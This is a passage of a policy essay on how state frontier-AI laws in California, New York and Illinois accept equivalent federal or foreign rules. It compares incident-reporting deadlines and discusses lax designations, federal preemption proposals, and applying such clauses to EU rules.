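The states differ in how much of their AI laws a federal rule could replace. In California and New York it could replace only the incident-reporting requirements, while in Illinois it could also replace those for safety plans and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. California and New York let state offices decide whether to designate an equivalent standard. Illinois requires its emergency agency to designate one, after consulting the attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois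 therefore gives developers more certainty, but its agency's judgement could affect more of the law.

### Would a slower federal deadline qualify?

If Congress required developers to report incidents within 10 days of discovering them, and the federal rule otherwise matched the state laws, it would qualify in California, where the deadline is 15 days. It should not qualify in New York, where the deadline is 72 hours. A developer could use its federal report in California but would still have to report to New York by the earlier deadline.

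A federal 72-hour deadline could also be too slow if its clock started later than New York's. Suppose a developer has good reason on 1 March to believe that its model caused a deadly accident, but confirms it only on 20 March. New York requires a report by 4 March. A federal rule that counted from confirmation would let the developer wait until 23 March.

Equivalence is harder to judge when the federal rule is weaker in one respect and stronger in another. For example, it might allow five days to report an incident but also cover thefts of model weights even when nobody is hurt. Officials could use the word "substantially" to treat such a rule as equivalent overall, and neither California's law nor New York's specifies how to weigh a slower report against a broader one. The laws could avoid the problem by requiring the federal rule to be at least as strict on every point, but then few federal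 rules would qualify.

### How the judgement could become lax

State officials decide whether a federal rule is equivalent, and political pressure could make them lenient. A governor who wants good relations with Washington or with developers could press the office to approve a weak federal rule. The office might also approve a good rule and then fail to notice when a federal agency amends it, so the duty to revoke approval works only if someone keeps checking the rule for changes.

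The condition also compares only what the rules require, not how well authorities enforce them. A federal agency could have a 72-hour reporting deadline and never ask why a company reported nothing. EASA's reliance on the FAA showed that a right to refuse approval helps little if nobody uses it in time.

New York guards against this better than California does. Developers that follow a federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report at the same time they send it to federal authorities, so state officials could notice late or missing reports. California's clause doesn't require copies, so its officials might have to ask the federal government what had happened. Both states could make a lax decision easier to challenge by publishing a point-by-point comparison of the state and federal rules with every designation.

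### Federal preemption

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress adopted the 10-day rule and barred states from having their own, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline without anyone having to judge whether the federal rule was as good. The equivalence clauses could not prevent this. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also preempts new rules by California cities on the same subject.

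Preemption can still leave people better protected if the federal rule is strong, especially in states that have no frontier law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft targets state laws on AI development and would also require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year.

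Twice-yearly audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois and new in the rest of the country. But unlike the state clauses, preemption would apply even if the federal rules were weaker than the state laws they replaced. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times.

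Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Athena Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard. The Trump administration has tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but an agency can sometimes override one if Congress has given it that power.

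The equivalence clauses may help the states in court. Judges sometimes find that a federal law overrides state law even when Congress did not say so, usually because the two conflict. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses make such a ruling less likely, since they let a developer meet state and federal requirements with the same work.

### Could a country write the same clause for foreign rules?

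The same design could also cover foreign law. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly came close to this by allowing a developer with a suitable safety plan to meet a state duty by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. But the bill named a particular foreign text instead of setting a test that foreign rules had to meet. If the EU later weakened its code, such a clause could weaken the state's protection too, unless the clause referred to a fixed version or required officials to review each change.

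Suppose Canada adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and accepted any foreign rule at least as strict. California's 15-day rule would not qualify. The EU's code of practice gives developers 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 days for a death. Canada could accept European reports only for infrastructure disruptions and would keep its own deadline for other incidents. Developers would save a little work, and Canada would not have to lower its standard.

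A country can use such a clause only if it has a rule of its own to compare with the foreign one. Canada, Britain and Japan have no binding duty to test frontier models before release, so none of them could yet judge whether a foreign testing duty was equivalent. A country also needs evaluators who can tell whether a foreign test would catch the same dangers, which is much harder than comparing two deadlines.

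The country would also need information from abroad. A foreign authority may keep incident reports confidential or be slow to share them, so the country should follow New York and require copies directly from the developer. It should also make failure to meet the foreign standard a breach of its own law, so that it can act if the foreign authority does not. Small countries could share the cost of assessing a foreign rule, as long as each kept the power to reject the result.

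The clause would do little to reassure a minister who fears losing access to models, because it saves developers work only where another large market has rules at least as strict.
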